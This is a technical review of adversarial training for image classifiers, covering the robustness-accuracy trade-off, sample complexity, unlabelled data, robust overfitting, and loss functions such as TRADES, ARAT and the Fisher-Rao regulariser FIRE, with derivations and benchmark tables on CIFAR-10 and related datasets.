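If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for any perturbation budget up to r. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered cat scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Changing the input by r changes each score by at most 1, so the "cat" score is still at most 1 and the others are still at least 1. The classifier is robust because its scores can't change quickly near the data, a property called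 local Lipschitzness. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255.

The proof depends on the distances between all images that could occur, but the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues argue that any closer pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. A harder problem is that the scores use distances to images nobody has collected. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm always learns a perfectly accurate one. But it proves that no algorithm that learns from a finite sample reaches even 51% robust accuracy on average across the family.

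Real networks do have trouble generalising after adversarial training. Yang and colleagues found that PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 gave 99.84% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.51% on the test images, a gap of 16.33 points, compared with 6.19 points for ordinary training. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the gap for PGD-AT was 49.94 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES (β = 6) on SVHN from 91.83% to 93.46% and its robust accuracy from 58.12% to 63.24%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of PGD-AT by 1.7 points but slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

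### How many examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. The proof uses two Gaussian classes in d dimensions with centres +θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^{1/4}.

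One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The example multiplied by its label gives the weights w of a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of w·x. Suppose d is a million, θ is 1 in every coordinate, and σ is 10. For a new input from the positive class, w·x averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so the prediction is almost always right.

An attacker can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The true signal is only 1, but noise makes the typical weight about 8 in size. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by about 2,000,000, and nearly every attacked input is misclassified. Averaging ten examples reduces the typical weight to about 2.6. The attack then lowers the score by only about 660,000, and the classifier remains accurate.

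For small fixed budgets, the number of examples n that robust learning needs satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where c and C are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is no better than guessing. The proof uses an attacker who estimates θ from the same training set. When n is small, every coordinate of the best estimate is below ε, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from a positive input, or add it to a negative one. As far as anyone can tell from the training data, both classes then have the same centre, and no classifier can separate them.

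The result depends on the data. If every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with ε below 1, and a single example again suffices. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding layer to networks for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and this greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

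In experiments on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This supports the theorem, but the theorem concerns robust accuracy and doesn't explain why adversarial training should lower clean accuracy. In the Gaussian problem, the classifier that averages many examples has higher clean and robust accuracy.

### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

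Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explained how clean accuracy can fall. They studied linear regression without noise, where the true weights have zero clean and robust error. When a model has more weights than examples, many choices of weights fit the data perfectly, and they assumed that training picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

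Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with label 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). Let the three coordinates of real inputs be uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1, 10 and 1. The clean error is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, each multiplied by the mean square of its coordinate. Here it is 1.

Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1. The first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest way to do that is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has moved towards the truth and the second has moved away from it. Because the second coordinate varies much more, the clean error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Writing θ₁ and θ₂ for the first two true weights (both positive or zero) and λ₁ and λ₂ for the mean squares of their coordinates, the extra example raises the clean error exactly when

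$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) \;>\; \lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled points, which can push errors into directions where real images vary a lot and so raise clean error. This increase disappears once there are enough examples to determine all the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images, as this mechanism predicts.

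Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary model trained on the labelled data to assign labels to unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains on all the data with a clean loss and a robust loss. The clean loss on the newly labelled inputs keeps the second model's predictions close to the first model's across the distribution of real inputs.

In the example, this means finding the weights that fit both points while changing the predictions of (0, 0, 1) on real inputs as little as possible. The first two weights a and b must still sum to 1, but training now minimises a² + 10b², which gives about (0.91, 0.09, 1). The clean error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this setting the clean error of robust self-training never exceeds the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The true weights satisfy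 every constraint, so moving from the ordinary model to the nearest weights that satisfy them can't increase the clean error. The theorem assumes a linear model, noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data.

### Adding 500,000 unlabelled images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues had already tried robust self-training on images in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained a classifier to search 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, for pictures resembling the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They kept 50,000 per class, excluding any close to a test image, and labelled them using a network with standard training. They then trained the final network with the TRADES loss on these pictures and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It reached 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES model.

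Raghunathan and colleagues also ran the method with PGD-AT and compared it with ordinary training on the same extra images. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with robustness measured by a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. For the clean accuracy of TRADES without extra images, the table uses the 84.9% given by Carmon and colleagues instead of the 84.0% that Raghunathan and colleagues report.

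| Training | Clean, labelled images only | Clean, 500,000 more | Robust, labelled images only | Robust, 500,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| PGD-AT | 87.3 | 91.8 | 45.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 63.1 |

PGD-AT and TRADES both improved in clean and robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training on the same images fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD-AT and from 10.3 to 6.7 for TRADES. AutoAttack would probably lower the robust accuracy figures by a few points.

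The clean loss on the new images matters, as the linear theory predicts. A variant that used the new images only to train for stable predictions reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 83.2%.

Correct labels matter much less than the number of images. On SVHN, at a budget of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues found that adding 531,000 images to a training set of 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% without the extra labels and to 86.4% with them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the gain in robust accuracy from the same number of labelled images.

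More than half of the loss in accuracy remains after an elevenfold increase in data, though, and each additional image helps less. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 100,000 extra images gave about half the robustness gain of 500,000. Later work has used far larger sets of generated images.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. Robust accuracy on the test images under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. The same decline appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with ℓ2 attacks. In ordinary training,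 by contrast, performance on test images usually keeps improving long after the network has fitted the training set.

Stopping training near the peak in robust accuracy recovers the lost accuracy. A separate set of 1,000 images is enough to choose when to stop without using the test set. Under the attack that Zhang and colleagues used for TRADES, PGD-AT with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent advantage of newer loss functions therefore came from when training stopped.

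Extra data also help here. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on the weights and two ways of altering training images, and none beat early stopping alone. Early stopping combined with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images raised the peak robust accuracy of a smaller network from 53.3% to 59.8%.

But robust overfitting doesn't explain the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 86.1% when robust accuracy peaked and 86.6% at the end of training, after robust accuracy had fallen sharply, so early stopping makes the loss of clean accuracy slightly larger. On ImageNet, both accuracies fell with further training, although the final results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

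Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, for well-separated classes, large networks exist that fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked images. The proof constructs these networks but, as with Yang and colleagues' classifier, doesn't show that training finds them.

### When more data widen the gap

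Some theoretical results contradict the prediction that more data reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied two Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ in each coordinate, and a linear model whose weights have a fixed maximum size. Ordinary training gives every coordinate the maximum weight. Adversarial training does so only if the training average of the coordinate times the label exceeds ε, and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

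If ε exceeds μ, each added example makes it more likely that the average falls below ε and adversarial training discards the coordinate, so the gap in clean loss keeps growing. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap grows at first and later shrinks to zero. With μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it grows until there are at least 6 examples when ε = 0.5 and at least 18 when ε = 0.9. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that the robust model's own clean loss can also rise with more data. When ε is slightly below μ, this loss falls, rises and falls again, and the range of sample sizes over which it rises becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.

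The loss in both analyses depends on the size of the weights as well as the number of mistakes, so the gap in loss can widen when the gap in accuracy does not. But Min and colleagues also counted errors in a simple two-dimensional problem, and more data again hurt when perturbations were large.

The gap keeps growing with more data only if the perturbation budget is larger than the signal, and Raghunathan and colleagues describe such perturbations as large enough to change the true label. The distances between CIFAR-10 images suggest that 8/255 is not that large for whole images. It could still exceed the signal in individual fragile features, as in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, so the theory alone is not enough to tell which case applies to photographs. The CIFAR-10 measurements suggest that the gap shrinks with more data, at least over the sizes tested.

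With very few training examples, adversarial training can lower even robust accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this effect for 20 or 50 training images of birds under motion-blur and lighting attacks. With more images, adversarial training improved robustness again.

Another objection is that it matters which examples the data contain, as well as how many. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT from 51.80% to 53.36%, and lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest left clean accuracy almost unchanged and lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

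Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising them. A network whose training set included the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them scored 0%. The network begins to memorise them just after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust accuracy on test images starts to fall. This matches Rice and colleagues' curves, including the small rise in clean accuracy. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had also traced robust overfitting to hard examples, and found that successful remedies all avoid fitting them.

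These results are evidence against the idea that every extra image improves robustness, but they are still largely consistent with the view that too little data causes the clean loss, because the hard images raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points. An image may also be hard because few others resemble it, in which case adding similar images might work better than deleting it. Robust accuracy improved until Lee and colleagues had removed about 20% of the training set, and then declined. Softening the labels of the hardest images, which trains the network towards less than full confidence on them, improved robustness by a similar amount to deletion, with only a marginal loss of clean accuracy.

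## The view that the training objective is at fault

More data reduces the drop in clean accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. Part of the remaining drop may come from the loss function. If PGD-AT and TRADES optimise for something other than accuracy and robustness, a better loss should raise clean accuracy with the same images and network without lowering robustness.

### Clean error plus boundary error

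An image counts towards robust error if the classifier gets it wrong before any attack, or if the classifier gets it right but a permitted change flips the prediction. Zhang and colleagues call the share of images that are right but can flip the boundary error, because these images lie within the attack budget of the decision boundary. No image counts twice, so

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

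In TRADES runs on WRN-34-10, raising β from 1 to 6 increased clean error by 3.72 percentage points and reduced boundary error, measured with PGD-20, by 11.19 points.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every input lies within ε of a border, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error. The trade-off arises here because the two classes touch. The classes in CIFAR-10 are more than 2ε apart, so both terms could in principle be zero there, and the split alone doesn't imply a trade-off.

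Clean error and boundary error are counts, which change in jumps and give training no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth upper bound. For two classes, let the sign of a score f(x) give the predicted class, and let y be +1 or −1. The clean prediction is wrong when f(x)y is negative, and an attack flips it when f(x)f(x′) is negative. Let φ be a smooth loss that is at least 1 for any input of zero or below, such as the logistic loss. Training can then minimise

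$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

They proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. In a test on handwritten 1s and 3s, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007.

For more than two classes, the TRADES loss replaces φ with a multi-class loss and sets β = 1/λ. The TRADES paper describes this step as a heuristic, and the proof doesn't cover it. The bound is also loose because boundary error includes only images that the classifier gets right, while the TRADES penalty applies to every image and so also rewards stable wrong answers.

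### What raising β does

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. The table gives results for seven of them, with accuracies in percent and robustness measured by PGD-20.

| β | Clean | Robust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 117.84 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 129.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 131.69 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 133.44 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 133.49 |
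| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 133.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 132.36 |

As β grows, each point of robust accuracy gained requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, robust accuracy rose by about 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between β = 1 and β = 5, it rose by 1.1 points for each point lost, and the last step, from 4 to 5, raised robust accuracy by 0.39 points while lowering clean accuracy by 1.18. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

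These pairs trace a curve, and a new method improves on TRADES only if its pair lies above that curve. Many published comparisons are not enough to tell whether it does. If a method has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than TRADES at one β, changing β might have had the same effect. Beating TRADES on both accuracies at one β is much better evidence, provided the two accuracies trade off around that β and the training is otherwise alike.

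Papers often rank methods by the sum or mean of clean and robust accuracy, which blurs the distinction between a better method and a different setting of the same method. In the table, lowering β from 5 to 2 raises the sum by 1.08 points without changing the method.

### Why constant predictions conflict with the true probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual definition of robust error is itself the problem. Let t(x) be the true label probabilities for an input, which can be less than certain when the input is ambiguous, and let p(x) be the model's prediction. Leaving out the average over inputs, they write the PGD-AT objective as the first expression below and propose the second in its place:

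$$\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \qquad\qquad \max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here x′ ranges over the ball of inputs within the attack budget of x. The PGD-AT objective rewards a model for predicting t(x) throughout the ball, even where the true probabilities differ from t(x). The replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction at each point with the true probabilities at that point.

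Suppose that images A and B are equally common and lie within each other's balls, and that the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an average PGD-AT loss of 0.135, because the loss also compares A's target with the prediction for B, and B's target with the prediction for A. A model that predicts 0.8 for both has a loss of 0.032, the lowest possible. Minimising the loss therefore favours a flat prediction over the true one. In a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 training examples, Pang and colleagues found that a network trained on the PGD-AT objective learned a smoother function than the true probabilities, while one trained on SCORE came close to them.

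The flat prediction of 0.8 still picks "cat" for both images. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label is the same everywhere in a ball. Under that assumption, any average of the true probabilities within the ball has the same top label, so flattening lowers the model's confidence but not its accuracy. The conflict can reduce accuracy only in combination with something else, such as a shortage of data, and Pang and colleagues expect some trade-off to remain when training examples are limited.

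### Squared error in place of KL divergence

Nobody knows the true probabilities at every altered image, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the missing gradients with generative models, but the estimates were too noisy to use. They turned instead to measures that satisfy the triangle inequality. For any such distance D, let R be the usual robust loss measured with D, S the self-consistent loss, and C the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within a ball. Then

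$$|R - C| \;\le\; S \;\le\; R + C.$$

Lowering R lowers the upper bound on S, so ordinary adversarial training helps at first. Once R falls below C, however, S can be no smaller than C − R, and further training moves the model away from the true probabilities. In the one-dimensional problem, S began to rise when R reached about 0.12, the value of C. Pang and colleagues suggest that this explains robust overfitting.

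KL divergence is not a distance in this sense. From A's probabilities to B's it is 0.116, and in the other direction 0.154. Plain distances trained poorly, though. With the straight-line distance, PGD-AT on ResNet-18 reached about 78% clean accuracy, compared with 83% for KL at the same learning rate. A second theorem extends a similar bound to convex increasing functions of a distance, such as its square. With squared error, the TRADES loss becomes

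$$\|y - p(x)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|p(x)-p(x')\|_2^2,$$

where y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Yin and Ruan call this variant TRADES (LSE) or TRADES (S). FIRE makes a parallel change, putting the squared Fisher-Rao distance in place of KL.

Squared error and KL differ most for unlikely classes. If an attack lowers a class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, that class adds 0.046 to the KL divergence and 0.0001 to the squared error. *THAT* (2021) makes the related criticism that, on problems with many classes, labels with almost no probability account for most of the KL penalty in TRADES.

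On ResNet-18 with β = 6, averaged over five runs, squared error raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. The robust gain is within the noise, but the clean gain is many times larger than the variation between runs. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, reducing β from 5 to 3 gave a similar gain in clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 0.97 points. At the same clean accuracy, squared error therefore seems to give roughly one point more robust accuracy than KL in this setting.

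The results for larger networks are harder to interpret because β changed along with the loss. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images and compared it with an earlier model trained with KL. That model had 85.97% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. Squared error gave 86.64% and 60.78% at β = 6, and 88.60% and 60.89% at β = 3. Most of the improvement in clean accuracy came from the lower β, and a model trained with KL might have gained from one too. In this sweep, β = 6 also gave slightly lower clean and robust accuracy than β = 4, so beating TRADES at β = 6 is weak evidence for squared error when there is this much data.

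### Asymmetric regularisation and separate batch statistics

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, kept the aim of making clean and attacked images produce similar values inside the network, but changed how training pursues it. Training can reduce a penalty on the difference between the two sets of values by pulling the attacked values towards the clean ones, which removes the effect of the attack, or by pulling the clean values towards the attacked ones, which spoils them. Waseda and colleagues found that the gradient pulling on the clean values often opposes the gradient of the classification loss. With a symmetric penalty, the two gradients conflicted for over 40% of the network's parameters.

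Their method, ARAT, blocks the pull on the clean values by treating them as constants. It also changes batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Attacked and clean images have different statistics, and a mixture suits neither. ARAT keeps one set of normalisation layers for each kind during training, but uses only the set for attacked images at test time. The loss is

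$$a\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_c(x),y\big) + \gamma\,D\big(h(z'),\,z_c\big),$$

where z′ and z_c are the internal values for the attacked and clean image, the subscript c marks the layers for clean images, and D is the cosine distance. The function h is a small extra network that steadies training. The weight a is the clean accuracy in the previous pass through the data, so attacked images count for more as clean accuracy improves.

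Conflicting gradients don't seem to be the main problem. On ResNet-18, blocking the pull alone removed most of the conflict but lowered clean accuracy from 82.93% to 82.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 45.21%. Separate normalisation alone raised them to 84.35% and 47.96%, and combining the two changes raised them to 85.51% and 49.30%. When Waseda and colleagues tested a trained ARAT network with its clean-image normalisation layers instead, leaving every other weight unchanged, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84% and robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

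Similar changes to TRADES, along with an added cross-entropy term on attacked images, raised clean accuracy on ResNet-18 from 81.25% to 85.62% and left robust accuracy at about 48.5%. The full ARAT reached 87.82% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy. Both methods beat default TRADES on both measures. On WRN-34-10 the comparison with default TRADES is inconclusive, since ARAT had higher clean accuracy (90.89% against 84.33%) but lower robust accuracy (50.77% against 51.75%).

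Waseda and colleagues also compared ARAT on WRN-34-10 with several versions of TRADES-AWP, which adds small worst-case changes to the weights during training. They moved along the trade-off curve by changing the training budget instead of β. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 4/255 | 89.36 | 50.67 |
| TRADES-AWP | 5/255 | 87.76 | 52.63 |
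| TRADES-AWP | 6/255 | 86.79 | 53.92 |
| TRADES-AWP | 8/255 | 84.88 | 55.35 |
| ARAT | 8/255 | 90.81 | 51.19 |
| ARAT | 9/255 | 89.83 | 52.60 |

ARAT trained at 9/255 has higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES-AWP trained at 4/255. It also matches the robust accuracy of TRADES-AWP trained at 5/255, with 2.07 points more clean accuracy. ARAT therefore has the better trade-off where clean accuracy is high. Averaging its weights over the course of training took it to 90.06% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy, but the most robust TRADES-AWP model still has higher robust accuracy. ARAT currently needs batch normalisation, so it can't be applied directly to transformers, which normalise differently.

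### Training two networks and mixing their weights

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the clean and robust losses separate by training two copies of a network, one on clean images and one on attacked images. Each copy uses plain cross-entropy and its own learning rate. A third copy, the global network, keeps a running average of a weighted mixture of their weights. The two copies train independently for the first 75 of 120 passes through the data. After that, both restart from the global network's weights every five passes, which stops them drifting too far apart to mix. Only the global network is kept after training, so the final model is no larger than usual, although training has to update two networks.

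On ResNet-18, Generalist++ reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.88% and 40.32% for TRADES at β = 1. On WRN-32-10 it reached 91.03% and 52.91%, compared with 87.20% and 49.81%. Generalist++ therefore lies above the TRADES curve near β = 1. The comparison omits larger values of β, at which TRADES is more robust. Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES to 81.25% clean and 48.54% robust accuracy, so a user who cares mainly about robustness might still prefer TRADES.

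Some of the advantage may come from averaging weights rather than from separating the tasks. Averaging raised ARAT's robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 by 3.26 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.83 points, and the global network in Generalist++ is also a running average of weights. The theoretical guarantee is also limited, because it assumes convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

The baselines in these tests also deserve some caution. When Wang, Mo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the squared-error method of Pang and colleagues, it reached 87.72% clean accuracy but only 32.70% under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues measured 49.44% under AutoAttack for their TRADES version, so the two groups evidently used different training settings.

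On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, Generalist++ reached 65.48% clean and 35.88% robust accuracy, compared with 64.02% and 34.96% for PGD-AT. These gains are smaller than those on CIFAR-10, and the test has no TRADES baseline.

### Smaller perturbations near the decision boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, began with training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can flip with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the size of the training perturbations on these boundary images barely affected the final robustness of a ResNet-18, and suitably small perturbations improved its clean accuracy. Shrinking the perturbations on all the other images reduced robustness. Using the full budget on boundary images therefore seems to lower clean accuracy with almost no gain in robustness.

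The RAAT method gives boundary images a smaller fixed perturbation and adds a consistency penalty. Training makes two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops, and attacks both. The penalty compares the network's prediction on a blend of the two attacked copies with the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked copies. The aim is for the network's internal values to change in proportion to the perturbation as long as the label stays the same.

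This is close to Pang and colleagues' objection to constant predictions and almost the opposite of ARAT's aim of keeping internal values from changing. The papers on both methods report better accuracies than TRADES, so better accuracy doesn't confirm the diagnosis that motivated a method.

RAAT's gains over strong baselines are small. The table gives averages of three runs on CIFAR-10, in percent. Cons-AT is an earlier method that penalises differences between the predictions on two attacked copies of the same image.

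| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, clean | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92 | 46.74 | 87.49 | 50.96 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 85.35 | 51.88 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 86.90 | 50.83 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 87.54 | 51.76 |
| RAAT++ | 79.70 | 47.50 | 82.80 | 52.10 |

On ResNet-18, RAAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES, which puts it above the TRADES curve at that setting. But it leads Cons-AT by 0.27 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 in robust accuracy, about one standard deviation each. On WRN-28-10, RAAT has 2.19 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and slightly less robust accuracy, but PGD-AT already achieves nearly all of that clean-accuracy gain. RAAT++, which uses a loss based on MART's, has 2.55 points less clean accuracy than TRADES and 0.22 points more robust accuracy, so on this network it looks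 like another point on a similar curve. The gains also shrink under stronger attacks. On ResNet-18, RAAT's lead over PGD-AT was 2.74 points under PGD-10 and 1.20 under AutoAttack.

Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages weights and counters robust overfitting. With a variant of ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.60% to 28.08%. Because ReBAT already includes weight averaging, these gains of less than one percentage point are a fairer estimate of what the method adds than the method's lead over TRADES.

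## Measuring changes in prediction by Fisher-Rao distance

TRADES and its squared-error variant differ in how they measure the gap between the clean and the attacked prediction. FIRE, the regulariser of Picot and colleagues, uses the square of the Fisher-Rao distance d, the length of the shortest path between the two predictions. The loss for one image is

$$\text{FIRE:}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(p(x),p(x')\big)^2$$

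During training, PGD searches for the x′ within the budget that maximises d. The weight λ has the same role as β in TRADES. At λ = 0 the loss is the ordinary training loss, and at a very high λ the network gives almost the same prediction for every image and classifies poorly.

### From probabilities to points on a sphere

For a coin, the squared length of a tiny change dp is dp²/(p(1 − p)), which equals dp²/p + dp²/(1 − p), one term for heads and one for tails. The same calculation for K classes gives

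$$ds^2 = \sum_k \frac{dp_k^2}{p_k}.$$

The division by $p_k$ makes these lengths awkward to add up, because the scale changes along the path. Square roots remove the problem. Let $z_k = 2\sqrt{p_k}$. Then $dz_k = dp_k/\sqrt{p_k}$, and the squared length becomes $\sum_k dz_k^2$, which is ordinary straight-line length. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the squares of the z values sum to 4, so every prediction is a point on a sphere of radius 2. The shortest path along a sphere is an arc, and its length is the radius times the angle between the two end points. The cosine of that angle is $\sum_k z_k z'_k/4$, or $\sum_k\sqrt{p_k p'_k}$, which gives

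$$d(p,p') = 2\arccos\Big(\sum_k \sqrt{p_k\,p'_k}\Big).$$

*FRInGe* (2026) uses the same geometry to trace a classifier's output back to its input. It recovers the predictions along the path by squaring the coordinates of each point on the arc. The prediction halfway from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) is (0.767, 0.233), whereas their average is (0.75, 0.25).

Picot and colleagues first define the distance through paths of images from x to x′. They switch to the sphere because Fisher information with respect to the image is degenerate, since an image has thousands of values but a prediction over K classes can vary in only K − 1 independent ways. The formula therefore gives the length of the shortest path through the space of all possible predictions. With more than two classes, that path may include predictions that the network doesn't make for any image, so the shortest path through its actual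 predictions may be longer.

With two classes, let h be the logit of the first class minus the logit of the second. The distance is then

$$d = 2\,\big|\arctan(e^{h'/2}) - \arctan(e^{h/2})\big|,$$

which agrees with the arcsine formula for the coin. Raising h from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 0.48, and raising it from 5 to 6 gives 0.064, so a change in the logits counts for much more when the classifier is unsure. Picot and colleagues proved that d never exceeds half the change in h. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, it follows that d is at most ε/2 times the sum of the absolute weights, so a penalty on the weights also limits the distance.

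Chentsov's theorem, cited in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye, 2024), gives a theoretical reason to measure lengths by Fisher information. It states that Fisher information is, up to a constant factor, the only such measure of small changes that stays the same when the description of the outcomes changes without adding information. Suppose a coin toss splits the first class of the example above into two halves, so that (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The Fisher-Rao distance stays the same, while the squared error falls from 0.18 to 0.135. KL divergence also stays the same, so this is an argument against squared error but not against TRADES.

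### Small changes, large changes and the limit of π

For the change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the sum of square roots is √0.54 + √0.04 = 0.935. Its arccosine is 0.363, so the Fisher-Rao distance is twice that, 0.726, and half the squared distance is 0.263. The KL divergence is 0.226 in this direction and 0.311 in the other, whereas the Fisher-Rao distance is the same both ways.

Half the squared distance is the natural quantity to compare with KL, because Picot and colleagues proved that the two agree for small changes. They differ for large changes, because KL has no upper limit and half the squared distance can't exceed about 4.93. This limit arises because the sum of square roots can't fall below zero, so d can't exceed π. The sum reaches zero when the attack moves all the probability to classes that had none.

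The table compares the penalties for two classes. The last two columns give the gradient with respect to the attacked h, which measures how strongly each penalty pulls the attacked prediction back towards the clean one.

| Probability of the first class, clean → attacked | ½d² | KL | Gradient of ½d² | Gradient of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.356 | 0.300 |
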